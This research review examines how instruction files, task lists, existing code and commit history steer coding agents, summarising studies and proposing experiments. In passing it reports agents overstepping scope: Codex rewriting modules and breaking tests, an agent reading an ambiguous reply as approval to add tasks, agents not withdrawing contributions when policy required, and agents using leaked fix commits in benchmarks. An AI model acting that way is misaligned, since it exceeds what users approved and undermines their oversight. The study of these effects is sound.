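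A bug report about a problem that no longer exists resembles a feature-list entry that still reads `"passes": false` after someone has built the feature. But Gloaguen and colleagues put the outdated claim in the user's request, where an agent has more reason to act on it. The missing experiment would mark some built features as failing and some unbuilt ones as passing in the feature list, then record whether agents rebuild the built features, skip the unbuilt ones, or run the application and correct the file.

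### Switching a plan on and off

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan that the agent writes for itself. In one arm, the harness prompted the model for a plan on the first turn, let it update the plan with a tool, and displayed the current version on every later turn. The other arm had no planning instructions, reminders or planning tool. The study ran four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on 89 command-line tasks.

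On SWE-bench Verified, whether the plan made runs longer or shorter depended on the model. Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest, typically ran for 5 turns without the plan and 40 with it. The share of its runs that ended without a single edit fell from 68.6% to 27.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the much larger Nemotron-3 550B, the plan reduced the median run from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model did less checking after its edits. Its success rate changed little (67.8% without the plan, 65.8% with it), but the cost per task fell by about 30%.

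Fan and colleagues intervened on the planning component, so the component as a whole caused the differences, apart from noise due to running each task only once. It is still unclear whether the plan's content mattered. The model wrote the plan itself, so the text reflected what it already intended to do. A reminder on every turn to keep working might have helped the weak model just as much. Separating the effect of the content from that of a reminder would have required an arm in which the harness showed the agent a different plan, such as one from another task. The plan also lasted only one session, and the benchmark had set the task.

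### How sixteen agents chose their next problem

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a project in which the agents had much more freedom. He set 16 agents to write a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Each session began in a fresh container with the same prompt, which told the agent to break the problem into pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect.

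The agents chose their own tasks, with no coordinating agent or master list to assign the work. They usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

The tests largely determined which task was the obvious next one. As long as hundreds of separate tests failed, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then wrote a new test script that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. The agents then ran into different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again.

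This is a before-and-after comparison in one project, but the mechanism is clear enough to be convincing. When Carlini changed the test script, the agents' next tasks changed too, and he never had to write down who should fix what. Tests may steer a project more strongly than lists do, because a failing test gives the agent evidence of a problem, while a list entry is only a claim that one exists. Carlini warns that with a poor test suite, Claude will solve the wrong problem.

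The episode also shows that agreement between sessions is weak evidence that an artifact influenced them. Sixteen agents chose the same bug because they ran the same model on the same code and the same test. If one of them had left the note "next: fix this bug", the other 15 would have appeared to follow it.

### Plan files and task files in real projects

Public repositories contain few examples of lists that agents used in their sessions. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub projects for plan files in the folders that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini use for them, and found 85 files in ten projects. One project held 66 of these files, and a single contributor had added 64 of them.

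The plans average 178 lines and mostly set out implementation steps, the files to change and the tests to run. Of the 85 plans, 78 appear in only one commit. A list that guides several sessions would normally change as the work advances, so most of these files were probably records of a single task. The search could not find plans under general names such as `docs/` or `specs/`, where a lasting feature list might well be. As Abubakar and colleagues point out, the repository data do not show whether an agent used a plan during the work or someone committed it by accident.

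Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, audited nine projects they had done with Claude Code, including a numerical solver, two book revisions and the paper itself. In their workflow, a main agent reads a task file that the user has approved and hands one task at a time to a new agent, along with the files it may change. The agents completed 288 of the 581 tasks listed in the task files. One book revision took eight rounds over fifteen days, and a video-analysis program took nine rounds over six days. After interruptions, work resumed from the ticked boxes and the log.

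That is the continuity a task file is supposed to provide, but the audit cannot show that the file provided it, because there was no arm without one. In three of the projects, a session that ran out of context also continued from an automatic summary, which is explicit memory and could have preserved the plan without the file. The agents that did the individual tasks did not choose their work, because each received one task and an instruction to do nothing else.

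The logs of one book project show that agents noted in four separate tasks that the text never referred to two of its figures. The main agent copied each remark into the log's list of findings, but nothing happened until the human authors noticed the problem themselves. The agents were following the workflow, which required them to record such problems without fixing them. The case shows that the same sentence can have very different consequences as a finding and as a task. In the same project, the main agent misread an ambiguous reply as approval, added four tasks to the approved file and had them carried out. For that work, the list was both a result of the agent's choices and a cause of them.

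Abdo and Brom also cite a small controlled pilot by Qu and colleagues, which used 76 pairs of scenarios. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was and was not in scope. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. The statement was in the prompt rather than in a file, but the result is direct evidence that a written boundary changes what an agent takes on.

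### Agents with notes but no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, examined what agents choose to do when no list assigns them work. He gave six models a store for notes and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs the agent carried out projects, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature.

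The pattern depended heavily on the model. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three of Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. If the pattern had nothing to do with the model, fewer than one model in six should show the same pattern in all three runs. Over ten cycles, one o3 agent began with ant colonies, invented a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, worked out some of its mathematics and wrote code to test it. This looks like a lasting objective that nobody had assigned. But Szeider's agents received their full message history in every cycle, so the notes may have contributed nothing to the continuity.

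Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, used a set-up closer to a series of fresh coding sessions. Their agent could read and write files, and after each run it lost its conversation and kept only what it had written to a file. Without user instructions, it proposed its own task. Over several runs it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and a temperature converter. These are common programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the choices to the model's training data.

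The notes affected these choices mainly by ruling tasks out. When the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, the next run often proposed it again. The agent also repeated tasks when it recorded a result without the task that had produced it. Its tasks varied most when it stored the task, the action and the outcome together. User feedback changed the next run's task but had no lasting effect, because the agent did not save it. Nachkov and colleagues give no counts, and Qwen3-4B is a very small model, so a current one might keep better records. Still, a progress note could work the same way in a coding project. It would influence the next task by stopping a session from redoing finished work, but the model's own habits, not the note, would determine what the session does instead.

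### Why agreement between sessions proves little

These defaults make it possible to work out how often sessions would agree by chance. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a session picks task $y$ when no artifact bears on the choice. Suppose one session writes down the task it would pick next, and the following session never opens the note. The two still agree with probability

$$\sum_y p(y)^2.$$

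If the model picks one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, both when writing the note and when choosing independently in a later session, the two picks match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A researcher reading the logs would find that sessions did the task named in the note about four times out of five, although the note had no effect.

Subtracting this figure from the observed agreement helps only if the researcher calculates the figure separately for each project. For example, sessions in one project might always start with export, and sessions in another with search. If the researcher pools the two projects and the choices split evenly, the formula predicts 50% agreement. The actual agreement is 100%, again with no influence from any note, and the whole gap comes from differences between the two codebases.

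A session may build features in the listed order without being influenced by the list, because some features depend on others. A sensible session would build user accounts before user profiles even without a list. The prompt also affects what a session does next. Anthropic's harness instructs each session to take one feature that does not yet pass, so a session that does this is following the prompt, and the list determines only which features qualify.

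Agreement between a note and the chosen task is stronger evidence of the note's influence when sessions almost never choose that task without it. If sessions on one codebase pick an accessibility audit in 1 run out of 50 without a note, and nearly all of them start one when a note names it, chance is not a plausible explanation. Half-finished audit code could still explain the match.

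## Instruction files that disagree with the code

An outdated instruction is useful for measuring influence because it points to a choice that sessions would seldom make on their own. If an instruction file names a test folder that no longer exists, and a fresh session tries to run the tests there, the path probably came from the file. Outdated instructions are also common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey in which Treude and Baltes checked the instruction files of 356 repositories and flagged possibly outdated code references in 23% of the repositories.

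### Three lines that went out of date

For their three-arm test, Mehtiyev and colleagues took one line from each of three active open-source projects. Each line was correct until the maintainers moved the code it referred to, and it then stayed in the file through at least two later edits.

- In pyflow, a Python tool for analysing programs, the line is a test command, `pytest tests/ifds`, for a folder that has moved.
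- In aghub, a project written in Rust, it is a procedure for adding a component, which puts the new code in a folder that has since moved to a separate package.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, it is the location of a piece of code that now sits in another file.

The researchers prepared 22 bugs in these projects, most of them small and deliberately introduced. The agent was Claude Code, running either Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Each model tried each bug five to seven times with the line left stale, and as many times again with it corrected and with it removed, for 732 runs in total. The prompt contained only the bug report. The table counts the runs in which the agent ran, read or wrote anything at the old path.

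| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The swap effect on the old path, which compares the stale line with the corrected one, is 0.975 for the test command, 0.69 for the procedure and 0 for the location.

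Whether the outdated line affected the agent depended on the task. Every pyflow bug fix ends with running the tests, and the line gives a command for that. In aghub, half of the bug reports said only that some "agent descriptor" behaved wrongly. Given one of these, Haiku went to the old folder in 20 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. The other reports named the faulty function and its current module. With these, Haiku usually searched for the function by name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs, but Sonnet still searched inside the old folder in 12 of 20. In cog, no bug required the file that had moved. The agent found the right file within two tool calls and never used the outdated line, although it was in the context window throughout.

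The line was therefore irrelevant to those six bugs, so the zero for cog doesn't show that agents ignore lines about locations. Each kind of instruction also came from a single repository with its own tasks, so the study can't rank commands, procedures and locations by influence.

The runs without the line show the agents' default choice. In aghub, agents used the old folder in a quarter of these runs because the structure of the code suggested it, although no file named it. The stale line raised use of the old folder by 0.44 over this default. The difference between the stale and corrected lines is larger, at 0.69, because the corrected line also stopped agents from guessing the old folder.

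Searching the transcripts for mentions of the instruction file would miss almost all of this influence. In the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent cited the file beforehand in only 2. It opened the file in none of them, because the text was already in its context window. Yet Sonnet copied the documented test command in full in 35 of its 40 pyflow runs with the stale line.

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. In pyflow, they succeeded in 79 of 80 runs in all three arms. The stale line seems to have added some work. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per pyflow bug with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. It also made 7.8 with no command, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this difference exploratory because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of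 comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

Agents wasted some of their work because a failed test command appeared to succeed. The stale command found no tests, but the agents had piped its output through `tail` or `head` to shorten it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repair ran no tests.

In 130 of the 133 runs, the agent then found the current location, usually by searching. It mentioned the mismatch in its final report in 21 runs but never suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent in the study edited one. The prompt asked only for a bug fix, so the agents might have updated the file if asked. Unless the file is corrected, the next session loads the same line, and the agent can take the same detour.

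### Conventions the code does not follow

When an instruction file refers to a missing folder, the agent eventually gets an error and can correct itself, but following an outdated coding convention usually produces no error that would force it to reconsider.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently uses one convention and the instruction file prescribes another. For example, the file might prescribe `print` for status messents where every module uses `logging`. Adding the requested feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds. Each kind appeared in both directions across the projects, with the file prescribing `logging` and the code using `print` in some of them, so a model's general preference for `logging` could not favour the file or the code overall. Claude Code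 with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total.

Without the extra sentence, the agents followed the project's instruction file in 90.1% of choices and the code in 4.2%. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

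Claude Code pointed out in its final reply that the instruction file disagreed with the code in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex mentioned this in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs.

The extra sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence added, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and Codex stopped rewriting modules. The sentence reached the model in the same message as the project's instruction file, so this is also a case of an instruction file steering an agent.

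Xu and Wu did not test agents without the project's instruction file, so their results do not show how strongly the code alone would have steered them. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) included that condition. In its test project, the existing code used the better of two forms for ten kinds of decision, such as storing money in whole cents instead of floating-point numbers. The study compared agents given a written standard that agreed with the code, one that prescribed the worse form, or no written standard. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

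| Written standard | Scored decisions | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| Absent | 1,065 | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

The swap effect of the standard on the better form is 1, the largest possible. These decisions all come from one project, and decisions within a trial are not independent, but the ten trials agreed completely under either standard.

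The top and bottom rows are less surprising given the middle row. With no standard, agents chose the better form only a third of the time, even though the code used it everywhere. The bad standard therefore didn't have to overcome a strong influence from the code. The runs with Xu and Wu's extra sentence show that agents can read conventions from code, but in this project they often didn't do so unprompted.

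Mohammadi and colleagues had to build the middle condition twice. Their first version deleted the standard but left an instruction in every task to reread it, so it tested how agents respond to a reference to a missing file. Experiments that remove an artifact also need to remove the references to it.

### Does the delivery route explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute the file's success to the instruction hierarchy, in which the file, as a user message, takes priority over code that arrives as tool output. This explanation predicts that agents will follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence delivered the same way as the file can reverse the outcome. Both predictions held. Claude Code puts emphatic text before its instruction files telling the model that it must follow them exactly, but this text wasn't necessary, since Codex adds no such text and followed the file more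 often.

However, the same results would appear if the route made no difference. Existing code only shows what someone did earlier, so an agent that reads the rule "use `print`" and then finds `logging` everywhere could reasonably infer that the team has adopted a new policy and has not converted the old modules yet. A rule's wording doesn't show whether the policy is outdated or new. One of Claude Code's replies listed the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, and Codex's rewrites are what a migration to a new policy would require.

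The effect of the added sentence is inconclusive because the sentence states which source takes precedence, so any agent that obeys clear instructions would change its behaviour. The request to report inconsistencies may also have made the agents compare file and code more carefully. In McMillan's study, a competing instruction alone did not reduce compliance. Agents added the required marker comment to 64.1% of functions when an imported AGENTS.md forbade comments inside functions unless they were documentation, against 63.7% without the contradiction. Xu and Wu's sentence may have worked because it ranked the two sources instead of only adding another demand.

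The experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that how a rule reaches the agent does not fully explain why it overrides the code. They put their rules in `STYLE.md`, a file that neither Claude Code nor Codex loads by default, and the tasks included an instruction to reread it, so the rules and the code probably both reached the agent as tool output. The agents still followed the rule in every contested decision in 39 trials across two harnesses, even when it prescribed the worse practice. The instruction to reread the file may have given it extra authority, but Mohammadi and colleagues do not settle the cause.

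Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, came closer to testing whether the route by which an instruction reaches the agent matters. They took four pairs of conflicting style rules, put the rules in each pair in different parts of the agent's input, and then swapped them. Across nine models and 889 decisive runs, rules in project files did as well as rules in the user's request or the system prompt, although a strict hierarchy would rank the system prompt above project files. All three beat rules in tool descriptions, and rules in the descriptions of reusable skills did worst. Only six of the nine models produced exactly this order when analysed separately. The experiment did not cover tool output, which is how code reaches the agent.

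A more direct test would keep Xu and Wu's projects and vary only how the rule and the existing code reach the agent. In one arm, CLAUDE.md would import the rule, so that it arrives in a user message. In another, the agent would have to open a file containing the same rule, so that it arrives as tool output. Examples of the existing code would also arrive either in a user message or as tool output. If the route decides the outcome, agents should follow the rule less often when it arrives as tool output, and follow the existing code more often when the code arrives in a user message. If they follow the rule in all four combinations, the likelier explanation is that it is written as a command. Dating the rule before or after the last change to the code would test whether agents see it as a new policy.

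### The same rule in different words

Agents do not follow every instruction they load. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* by adding one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks from ten repositories. The rule required a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. They worded it in four ways: a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function…") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify… without…"). The table shows the share of sessions in which every such function had the marker.

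| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions require the same thing, so switching between them is a placebo edit. With Sonnet 5, that edit moved compliance by up to 54 points. If a swap test worded one version of a file as an instruction and its rival as a prohibition, this effect could look like a preference between the two options. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence per style, so the differences may come from those particular sentences. The very low rates in the last two rows could come from the models, the harness or the combination.

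These rates are lower than Xu and Wu's partly because the measure is stricter, since one missing marker fails the whole session. If an agent added the marker to 95% of functions independently, a session with five functions would pass 77% of the time. McMillan, who counted functions separately, found the marker in 67.7% of them under a standard configuration. Compliance there also depended on the task, ranging from 45.1% when refactoring a sidebar to 84.4% when writing a button.

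An agent's choices can also match an instruction file by coincidence. Huang and colleagues reran coding tasks without particular rules to see what models do by default. Each of the 12 models complied less often with rules that oppose its defaults than with rules in general, by 5.8 points on average. Voria et al. (*Do They Do as They Are Told?*, 2026) checked agents' commits in real projects against those projects' instruction files. Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The study's checks were lenient, so actual compliance is probably lower, and some of it would have happened without the files.

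### Why success hardly moves

Adding or removing whole instruction files also made little difference to success in two studies. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026) compared four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Agent-generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and increased costs by more than 20%. Khatri (July 2026) also found no clear effect on Codex, which solved 56.9% of its tasks with the file and 58.8% without it.

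The files still changed what agents did. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that use `uv` are more likely to mention it, which could explain part of the gap, but adding the files also increased `uv` use.

A short calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose two versions of a file affect success only through one choice between two options. Let $\Delta$ be the swap effect on the first option, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the success rates of sessions that take the first and the second. The difference in success between the two versions is then

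$$\Delta_{\text{success}} = \Delta \,(s_1 - s_2).$$

If both options lead to success equally often, the difference is zero no matter how strongly the file steers the choice. This happened in pyflow, where the swap effect was 0.975 but agents fixed the bug whether or not they first tried the old folder. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the extra sentence raised the share of Claude Code's choices that matched the code from 7.5% to 94.4%, but the agent passed all the tests in both conditions.

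A fairly small change in how often Codex rewrote existing modules had a large effect on success, unlike the much larger change in conventions, which had none. Without the sentence, Codex rewrote existing modules in 25% of its runs. Only 3 of those 20 runs passed the tests, while all the others passed. With the sentence, there were no rewrites. The formula gives 0.25 × (1.00 − 0.15) ≈ 0.21, which is the whole of the rise in the pass rate from 78.8% to 100%.

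A choice may not affect success for several reasons. The tests may not check it, as with `print` and `logging`. The agent may recover from a bad choice and lose only a few tool calls. The task may also depend on something the file does not provide. Khatri examined the runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agent lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the agent retried after a failure instead of refreshing an access token in advance. In another, it knew the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. Khatri reran two such tasks with and without the project's AGENTS.md, and including the file never turned a failure into a pass.

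Success is therefore the wrong measure of steering, and even the finished code may not show it. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same patch, byte for byte, whether the test command was stale, corrected or missing. The influence was visible only in the tool calls, so an experimenter has to record what the agent does and score the choice that the instruction file addresses.

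Almost all the choices in these studies concern how to do an assigned task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) is a partial exception, because some of the open-source policies it tested required the agent to abandon the task. All the agents complied when told to run extra checks or disclose the use of AI, but none reliably withdrew the contribution when told to, even when shown the exact rule. The harness did not load the file containing the policy, and agents left to themselves opened it in only 3.5% of 347 runs.

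## Planted code patterns and commit history

In the experiments on outdated instruction files, agents usually followed a written rule over the existing code when the two conflicted. Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly code steers an agent when no rule opposes it. They planted patterns in existing code and recorded which ones agents copied across 5,625 sessions.

### Two correct ways to write the same feature

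Most of the sessions used a small web application for managing projects and tasks. It has six endpoints (addresses where other programs can create, update or list tasks and projects), each in its own file. In each of these sessions, the agent started from a fresh copy and was asked to add an endpoint that retrieves a single task. The request left one choice open, such as whether to return the task's ID as a number (`1`) or as text (`"1"`). Zhu and colleagues used six such pairs of options, covering naming, data formats and code structure. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, with 15 sessions per condition.

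The hidden tests accept both options in every pair, and a separate program records which one the agent chose. This is a good design for other experiments on artifacts to follow. If one option were harder to build, an agent might avoid it or fail at it, and the experimenter could not separate the file's influence from the agent's skill. The same approach would suit a feature list if the experimenter picked two features the agent can build equally well.

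To find the default choices, Zhu and colleagues removed all six endpoints. In 359 of 360 sessions, the agents then chose the same option within each pair, always the most direct one, such as returning the ID as stored. Switching all six endpoints from the default to the opposite option raised the number of sessions using the opposite option from 0 to 359 of 360, a swap effect of 0.997.

However, the prompt told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the choice at issue. The agents were obeying the prompt and used the code to work out which option it called for. This may explain why existing code had much less influence in the project that Mohammadi and colleagues built. The 0.997 figure is therefore probably close to the most influence that existing code can have when a project's owner has asked for consistency.

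### Which examples agents copy

The new endpoint belongs with the task endpoints, so Zhu and colleagues could test whether nearby examples influence the agent more. They planted the alternative option in one, two or all three endpoints of one group and left the other group unchanged.

| Endpoints with the planted option | Planted in task endpoints | Planted in project endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
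| One | 74 of 359 (21%) | 0 of 360 |
| Two | 175 of 360 (49%) | 0 of 359 |
| All three | 347 of 360 (96%) | 13 of 360 (4%) |

Even 4% overstates the project endpoints' influence, because seven of those 13 sessions involved the one pair in which the planted option was also the agents' default.

In all 45 sessions in which Sonnet had to choose an ID format and some project files used text IDs, those files were in its context. Sonnet discussed the conflict in 22 of these sessions, but it followed the task files every time. An artifact doesn't necessarily affect an agent's choices just because the agent has read it. The project files differ from the task files in both subject and location, so the study can't determine which difference explains the preference.

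The averages also combine very different patterns. A single task file with text IDs steered Sonnet in 10 of 15 sessions. For the naming of true/false fields, two files out of three steered the four agents in only 1 of 60 sessions, while three files steered them in all 60.

The file that holds the example also matters. Sonnet's 10 of 15 came from planting text IDs in the endpoint that lists tasks. The same pattern produced 1 of 15 in the endpoint that creates tasks and 3 of 15 in the one that updates them. In a test of field names, one example in the list endpoint changed Sonnet's choice in 11 of 15 sessions, but two examples in the other two files changed it in none. GPT-6 Sol went from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15 when two examples of text IDs were moved. Only Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect of placement.

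Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list endpoint matters so much. It is the only one of the three that just reads tasks, as the new endpoint does, so the agents may have used it as their template. An experimenter who plants a pattern in one arbitrary file could measure an effect of nearly zero or nearly one, depending on the file. Planting it in each candidate file in turn avoids this problem.

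The preference for nearby code also held in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents followed the local style of error handling in all 945 sessions that passed the tests and that the researchers could classify. They followed the local response format less consistently. When the nearby code wrapped its responses in an outer `data` field, agents did the same in 148 of 210 sessions, and they never added the wrapper when the nearby code lacked it. In the Go project, GPT-6 Sol copied the wrapper in all 30 sessions, a swap effect of 1, while Sonnet never copied it, a swap effect of 0.

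### A written rule or one more example

Zhu and colleagues then made all six endpoints use the alternative to a target option and tried to steer the agents towards the target through the task description. They tested two pairs with two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

| Added to the task description | Sessions that used the target and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the target | 38 of 60 |
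| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The examples in the request failed only with Sonnet, which used the target in 8 of 15 sessions for the response format and in none of 15 for text IDs. Yet a single file with text IDs had led Sonnet to use them in two thirds of sessions when that file was the list endpoint. If rank in the instruction hierarchy decided such cases, the example in the request should have had more effect than the file, because a user's request outranks tool output.

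Both the written rule and Xu and Wu's added sentence had the advantage of stating that they took precedence over the existing code. Testing a rule without that statement would show how much of the 59 depends on it. The written rule also worked in all 60 sessions when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the project's instruction file. In the open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

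### Inherited faults

Agents can copy faults as readily as conventions. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice in fresh sessions, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the agent's own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

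Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when their solutions also had to pass the earlier tasks' tests. On the first task, where both arms started from identical code, the own-code arm did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

In one sequence, the agent had to make a program accept text directly as well as from a file. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. In the next session, the same agent had to extend this feature. It succeeded when it started from the developers' version, but when it started from its own, it read the faulty line-splitting code, reused it, and failed again. The agent never saw the tests, so it had no failing result to show that the code was wrong.

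Agent-written code in general seems to have little influence. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the later task, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' (+2.7 points, interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues measured the agents' success but not which patterns they copied, so the two versions may still have led to very different choices.

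### Do agents read the commit history?

A commit message can give information that the code lacks, such as why someone removed a function, but it can also be wrong even when the code works.

Some of the best evidence that agents use commits comes from a flaw in SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark that gives agents a project as it stood before a particular repair. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the benchmark's public copies still contained later commits, including the repair itself. When they removed those commits without changing the working files, the success rate of Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, and that of Qwen3-Coder Next fell from 57.8% to 43.4%. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each lost between three and four points, while ten other commercial models changed by at most slightly more than one point.

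The transcripts support this explanation. In 4.7% of the tasks, Opus 4.6 displayed the exact commit containing the fix and then solved the task. This figure undercounts the use of later history, since an agent can find the same change in other ways, such as by listing all changes to a file.

Models differ in whether they consult the commit history, and a prompt can change whether they do. Removing the later commits barely changed the share of tasks Qwen3.5 27B solved (47.4% with them, 47.7% without). When Gupta and colleagues told it to consult the history before editing any file, it solved 55.5% with the later commits available. Some of this gain could come from older commits, because no arm tested the instruction with the later commits removed.

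Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the same flaw in another benchmark. They compared eight models' scores on 300 tasks before and after removing the later commits. No model scored higher after the removal, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, but they ran each model only once in each condition.

In both studies only the history changed, so it caused the losses, apart from run-to-run noise. But these commits contained the answer to the task, which a working project's history never does. The results therefore show that some agents search past commits and use what they find, but not that an ordinary commit steers an agent's choices.

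An agent may also receive commit information without asking for it. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code collects summaries of the five latest commits before its first tool call. Recent commits can therefore reach the model automatically, as instruction files do, while the agent has to search for older ones.

### What the messages contribute

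Kondo and colleagues also came closest to isolating the effect of commit messages. They asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, to find the commits that had introduced 79 known bugs in Java projects. In 54% of the 237 runs, its first Git command listed only the first lines of commit messages. The researchers then deleted every message and left the code and the order of commits intact. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.771 to 0.751 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent made a third more tool calls, because it had to work out from the code changes what it would otherwise have read in the messages.

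The agent had used the commit messages as an index to the code. Deleting them slows the agent down, but false messages might send it to the wrong place, which this experiment did not test. The task was also about history, so the high rate of reading history is weak evidence of how often an agent would read it while building a feature.

Some cases in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) show agents using commit messages in ordinary repairs. The researchers took 453 large changes in which an agent had broken working features. Their tool split each change into a series of smaller commits with newly generated messages, and other agents then repaired the same broken code with or without this history. With the history, the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 26.9% to 31.3%, and that of Nemotron, another open model, from 30.8% to 36.0%. Of four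 further models, two improved, one stayed level and one did slightly worse. Agents given the history were also told which commit had probably caused the failure, so the messages explain only part of the improvement.

In one case, a new function call erased data before the program had read it. Without the commit history, Qwen deleted the call, which fixed the original fault but broke three other tests. With the history, Qwen read the commit message explaining why the call was there and moved it to a later point instead.

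In another case, the message was false. An agent had deleted necessary line breaks from a program's help text, and the generated message described them as redundant. Qwen found the deletion and proposed several times to restore the line breaks, but each time it returned to the message and wondered whether the tests were wrong instead. It ran out of steps without changing anything. In a second attempt, it had similar doubts but restored the line breaks.

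These are two attempts by one model, and Jiang and colleagues note that they did not control the quality of the messages. Still, the false message was a mistake by the model that split the change into commits, not something planted, and agents that write their own commit messages can make the same mistake. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents could produce misleading descriptions at scale because they write them without human oversight.

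### An experiment on misleading commits

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives fresh coding sessions the same code but varies whether the commit messages are true. Research on getting flawed changes past reviewers measures whether a reviewer approves a change, not what a later session does with the project.

The experiment needs to vary the commit message and the code separately. Suppose an application exports data as CSV and may or may not also export Excel files. Its commit history contains one of two messages.

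| Commit message | Excel export is missing | Excel export works |
|---|---|---|
| "Add CSV export, Excel still to do" | Message is accurate | Message is false |
| "Finish export: CSV and Excel" | Message is false | Message is accurate |

Each cell gets the same prompt, "Continue the project", and the experimenter counts the sessions that start work on Excel export. The two rows differ only in the message, and the two columns differ only in the code. Comparing rows within a column therefore measures the effect of the message, and comparing columns within a row measures the effect of the code. If only one of them matters, the counts will differ only in that comparison.

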